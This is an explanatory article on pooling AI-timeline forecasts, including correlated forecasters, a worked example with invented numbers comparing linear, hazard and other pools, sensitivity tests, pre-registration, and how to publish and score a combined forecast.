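If Metaculus, Samotsvety and a prediction market all give dates in the 2030s or early 2040s, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the people behind them mostly haven't worked separately. One reader of Epoch's review commented that Karnofsky and Cotra influence each other through conversation, and that the Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasts already take biological anchors into account. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and therefore gave more weight to semi-informative priors.

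Some of the links are easy to trace. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety and worked on AI 2027. Traders on a Manifold question copied from Metaculus can look up the Metaculus median before they bet. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes how the site's users explain their forecasts in comments so that others can learn from them. The site hides the community forecast when a question opens so that early answers don't influence later ones, but that period ended long ago for a question that opened in 2020.

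Language models are a newer way that forecasters can come to share the same errors. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Metaculus excludes bots from its community forecast by default, but that doesn't remove an error that many people picked up from the same model.

A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose a careful pool has a 70% chance of pointing to AGI before 2035 if that is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% sees three pools that all point to AGI before 2035:

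| How the second and third pools work | Probability of AGI before 2035 |
|---|---|
| Both are independent of the first | 93% |
| Each copies the first 80% of the time | 74% |
| Both always copy the first | 70% |

If the second pool copies the first 80% of the time, disagreement is much more informative than agreement. After the first pool, the probability is 70%. If the second pool agrees, the probability rises only to 72%, because it would probably have agreed anyway. If it disagrees, it must have made its own forecast, and the probability falls back to 50%. A reader who finds one dissenting pool among several that agree should therefore check its reasons before trimming it as an outlier.

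Pools can also agree because their forecasters are all responding to the same good evidence. If a new AI system does work that forecasters had expected to be five years away, most timelines should get shorter. That evidence still counts only once, however many pools reflect it. The best check on whether forecasters would have reached the same date alone is what they predicted before seeing anyone else's forecast, so it helps if a publisher keeps those first answers alongside the final ones.

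## Combining four forecasts from start to finish

Suppose a planner has four forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive, all made at the start of 2027. The numbers are invented. Each row gives the probability that the milestone will have happened by 1 January of the year at the top of the column.

| Source | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 35% | 65% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 2032.5 |
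| Forecasting crowd | 20% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 95% | 2035.0 |
| Expert survey | 5% | 18% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 2048.8 |
| Reference class | 2% | 6% | 16% | 30% | 55% | 2092.0 |

The last column comes from drawing straight lines between the points. The reference class rises from 30% in 2060 to 55% in 2100, so it reaches 50% four fifths of the way along, in 2092. A date of 2032.5 means the middle of 2032. The decimals let readers check the arithmetic, but they don't belong in a published forecast.

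The example assumes that all four sources forecast the same milestone with no conditions attached, which is seldom true of real sources. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The planner would have to allow for the chance of a slowdown before adding that forecast to a pool. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so the invented trend row is cautious by comparison.

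### Six pools of the same four forecasts

The equal-weight linear pool is the easiest to calculate. The four probabilities average 34.75% for 2035 and 55.25% for 2045. The pool is 15.25 points short of 50% in 2035 and gains 20.5 points over the next decade, so by linear interpolation it reaches 50% after 7.4 years, in 2042.4.

A hazard pool takes more steps. The trend model's probability rises by 20 points between 2035 and 2045, out of the 35 points that remained in 2035, which is a hazard of 57%. The other three hazards are 50%, 33% and 11%, and the average of all four is 37.7%. The equal-weight hazard pool gives a 63.1% chance of no milestone by 2035, so its chance of none by 2045 is 0.631 × 0.623, or 39.3%.

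The table also includes a hazard pool that weights the forecasts 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (in the order of the rows above) up to 2035 and equally afterwards.

| Pool | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 15.5% | 34.8% | 55.3% | 69.0% | 83.0% | 2042.4 |
| Median of probabilities | 12.5% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 90.0% | 2041.2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.9% | 28.7% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 2042.8 |
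| Mean of dates | 5.6% | 17.8% | 38.6% | above 55% | above 55% | 2052.1 |
| Hazard pool, equal weights | 15.5% | 36.9% | 60.7% | 76.3% | 88.6% | 2040.5 |
| Hazard pool, weights changing in 2035 | 21.2% | 47.1% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 90.5% | 2036.5 |

Four of the six pools reach 50% within about two years of one another. Their forecasts for 2030 differ much more, with the odds pool giving 9.9% and the linear pool 15.5%. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 12% would be justified under the linear pool but not under the odds pool, even though the two pools reach 50% a few months apart.

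The mean of dates is about ten years later than the linear pool, mostly because of the reference class. If the reference class forecast had been 45% by 2100 instead of 55%, it would have no 50% date this century, and the planner would have to make one up before taking the average. The linear pool's 50% date wouldn't change. The mean of dates also has no stated values above 55%, because the reference class forecast stops there.

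Some evidence favours averaging dates. According to Wang and colleagues, Busetti (2017) found that quantile averaging did better than both linear and logarithmic pooling when individual forecasts had large biases. Forecasts whose 50% dates are 60 years apart may well be biased. But averaging dates cancels those biases only if they point in opposite directions, and in this example the result would still depend on one source's forecast for the 2090s.

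### Where the six years come from

The hazard pool with changing weights reaches 50% six years before the equal-weight linear pool. The two pools differ in both pooling method and weights, so the planner can measure the effect of each by changing one at a time.

Pooling hazards with equal weights moves the date 1.9 years earlier, from 2042.4 to 2040.5. Changing the weights then moves it another 4.0 years earlier, to 2036.5.

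The split depends on the order. The planner can keep the linear pool's automatic updating and change the starting weights first, which gives 2037.8. Removing the updating then accounts for only 1.3 years. (Applying the new weights directly to the cumulative probabilities wouldn't work, because the pool would drop from 45% to 35% when the weights changed in 2035.)

A *Shapley value* deals with this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, use it to divide the credit for a combined forecast's accuracy among its members. Here the Shapley values are about 1.6 years for pooling hazards and 4.3 years for the weights, so the weights account for nearly three quarters of the shift.

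The effect of pooling hazards has a close parallel in disk drives. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus*, a 2026 analysis of drive lifetimes, describes a fleet that mixes drive models with different but constant failure rates. The fleet's failure rate falls with age because the weaker drives fail first, although no single drive becomes more reliable. In the linear pool, the trend model corresponds to the weaker drives. By 2035 it has only 13% of the weight, so the pool's hazard for the next decade is 31%. The equal-weight hazard pool keeps the trend model's weight at 25%, so that pool's hazard for the same decade is 38%.

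A weight in a hazard pool therefore doesn't mean the same as a weight in a linear pool. Cunen and colleagues combined two forecasts of the first hard freeze at Torsby in Sweden, estimating the weights from 19 past years. The seasonal forecast's weight was 0.49 in the linear pool and 0.09 in their hazard method, yet the two combined curves were similar. The weights differ partly because the hazard method weights individual simulations, and the seasonal forecast had about 50 of them while the other forecast had 11.

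The planner also needs a reason for the weights, which nobody can test. In a linear pool, using 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at every date gives 2037.2, and reversing them gives 2051.6, a difference of about 14 years. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people with short and long timelines in the 2025 survey, so the available record gives little reason to favour the trend model.

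Equal weights aren't always safe either. In Cunen and colleagues' simulations with 20 past years, every combination they tried did worse than the better source alone when one source had much more information than the other. For AI milestones, it's hard to know which source is better.

### Leaving out one source at a time

The planner should next remove the sources one at a time, pool the other three with equal weights, and see how far the 50% date moves. In the table, a positive number means the date gets later.

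| Source left out | Linear pool | Median of probabilities | Mean of dates | Hazard pool | Linear pool's chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | +7.0 years | +7.6 years | +6.5 years | +5.4 years | 9% |
| Forecasting crowd | +4.0 years | +7.6 years | +5.7 years | +2.3 years | 14% |
| Expert survey | −2.2 years | −6.2 years | +1.1 years | −2.3 years | 19% |
| Reference class | −5.1 years | −6.2 years | −13.3 years | −3.9 years | 20% |

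The linear pool's date ranges from 2037 to 2049 depending on which source is left out. This 12-year range is much wider than the gap between the linear pool and the odds pool, so checking the list of sources matters more here than choosing between the two formulas.

The median is unstable for a method that people choose for its robustness. With four sources, it is the average of the crowd and survey dates, which are 14 years apart. Removing any source leaves three, so the median becomes the middle date and moves by at least six years.

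A large shift doesn't mean that the source is wrong. Kim, Ray and Reich measured how much each model helped the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by comparing the combined forecast's accuracy with and without that model. In forecasts made in late November 2021 for deaths in Massachusetts four weeks later, three of the models had error scores of 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4. The model with the worst score, 123.4, was the most useful of the three in the combination because it predicted too many deaths while most of the others predicted too few. Until the outcome is known, the planner can measure how much a source influences the combined forecast, but not whether it helps.

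Removing one source at a time can also miss a problem that two sources share. If the crowd mostly follows the trend model, the two should share a weight of one third, with a third each for the survey and the reference class. The linear pool then reaches 50% in 2048.0, more than five years later than before. The planner can't tell from the four rows how much the crowd copies the trend model, but can publish this date next to the original one.

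It also helps to change a source's numbers without removing it. Lifland and colleagues had updated their forecasts less than three months before the November post. Even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now estimate it has. If similar news raised the trend row to 70%, 85%, 93%, 96% and 98%, the pool's 50% date would move only 1.6 years earlier, from 2042.4 to 2040.9, but its chance by 2030 would rise from 15.5% to 24%. A planner who follows only the 50% date would see little change.

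Other evidence could support lowering the trend row instead. Naam argues that the gap between trend projections and AI's performance on real work is growing every month. The most that someone convinced by this could do is give the trend model no weight. In the test without that model, the pool gives a date of about 2049 and a 9% chance by 2030.

### Writing the rule down first

The six pools give dates from 2036.5 to 2052.1. Anyone who calculates all six before choosing one can find a respectable argument for whichever date they prefer, and may not realise they are doing it.

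This can happen even when the outcomes are known. The AI Futures Project's grades for 2025 ranged from 58% to 84% of the forecast pace, depending on the averaging method. The project had a reason for preferring the lower figures, but readers would have more confidence in an averaging rule published before the grades.

For this example, the planner could write the following before collecting any forecasts:

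- the definition of the milestone, and the last day on which a forecast can enter the pool
- an equal-weight linear pool, with straight lines between the stated points
- the tests to publish with it, which are leaving out each source and giving the trend model and the crowd a shared weight
- the dates to report (2030, 2045 and 2100) and the day of the first score

If the weights are unequal, the note should also explain what they mean. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be accurate, but for people's forecasts it asked how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated. If a pool combines a trend model with a crowd forecast, the weights for both need to be based on the same question, and it has to make sense for both.

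Testing the spreadsheet on invented numbers like these helps the planner find mistakes before seeing the real answer. Some problems will appear only with real data, such as a source that answers 0% when the rule is to average odds. The planner can then reasonably change the rule, as long as they disclose the change and publish the results under both the old and new rules where both exist.

### What to publish

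A single year is memorable but easy to misunderstand. Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, points out that if someone says "four years", almost everyone will hear something like "between three and five years". He adds that most people will feel entitled to call the prediction wrong if the event hasn't happened by the named year, though the forecaster may mean only a 50% chance that it happens by then.

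Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve. His short summary of the 2023 ESPAI for AI Impacts gives only the 20% and 80% dates. In the invented example, the same format would give 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2091. Probabilities for 2030 and 2045 seem better here because all four sources gave figures for those years, so they don't rely on interpolation.

Another option is to divide the future into periods, as Ord does with American presidential terms. The equal-weight linear pool gives:

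| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives then |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 15.5% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 19.3% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 20.5% |
| 2045 to 2060 | 13.8% |
| 2060 to 2100 | 14.0% |
| Later or never | 17.0% |

This makes the last row hard to overlook and shows that no period has a one in four chance. But it is more detail than most people want in conversation. One reader, who thought even three numbers would confuse most people, asked Ord how to explain timelines to friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

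The spread among sources should appear next to the pooled curve. For a survey with thousands of respondents, a shaded band covering the middle half of respondents works well. In Adamczewski's chart, that band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, when the pooled curve is at 20%. With four sources, the planner can draw all four curves. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly reports its groups separately, but in words. Asked when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

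A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much individual forecasts differ. Earlier ESPAI charts had a narrow 95% band around the pooled curve. The band showed how precisely the survey had estimated the average answer, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

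For the table of four sources, a good summary sentence would be:

Combined with equal weight, the four forecasts give this milestone about a 16% chance by 2030 and a 55% chance by 2045. The individual forecasts range from 2% to 35% for 2030 and from 16% to 85% for 2045.

A misleading one would be:

> Forecasters expect the milestone to arrive in 2042.

No source has a 50% date within six years of 2042, and the pooled forecast gives that year only about a 2% chance. The short sentence also suggests that the sources agree, although their dates differ by decades.

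Newspapers made a related mistake with real forecasts. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed articles that compared the group's old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a new median or with the output of a model whose inputs were all set to their medians. These are three different kinds of date. The lead author's median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030, but comparing the scenario's date of 2027 with the new median makes the change look about a year larger. Publishers of a pooled forecast can make this mistake less likely by giving the same statistic for the old and new forecasts and labelling both figures.

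The publication should also include the first scoring date, which in this example is 1 January 2030. The pool's 15.5% gets a Brier score of 0.024 if the milestone has not happened by then and 0.714 if it has. The planner should score the four sources on the same day, then repeat the scoring in 2035 and 2045.

If the milestone hasn't been reached by the start of 2030 and nobody has learned anything else, the pool's 50% date moves from 2042.4 to 2047.7. Publishing this later date in advance as well will keep readers from thinking the forecasters changed their minds when the date moves back five years.
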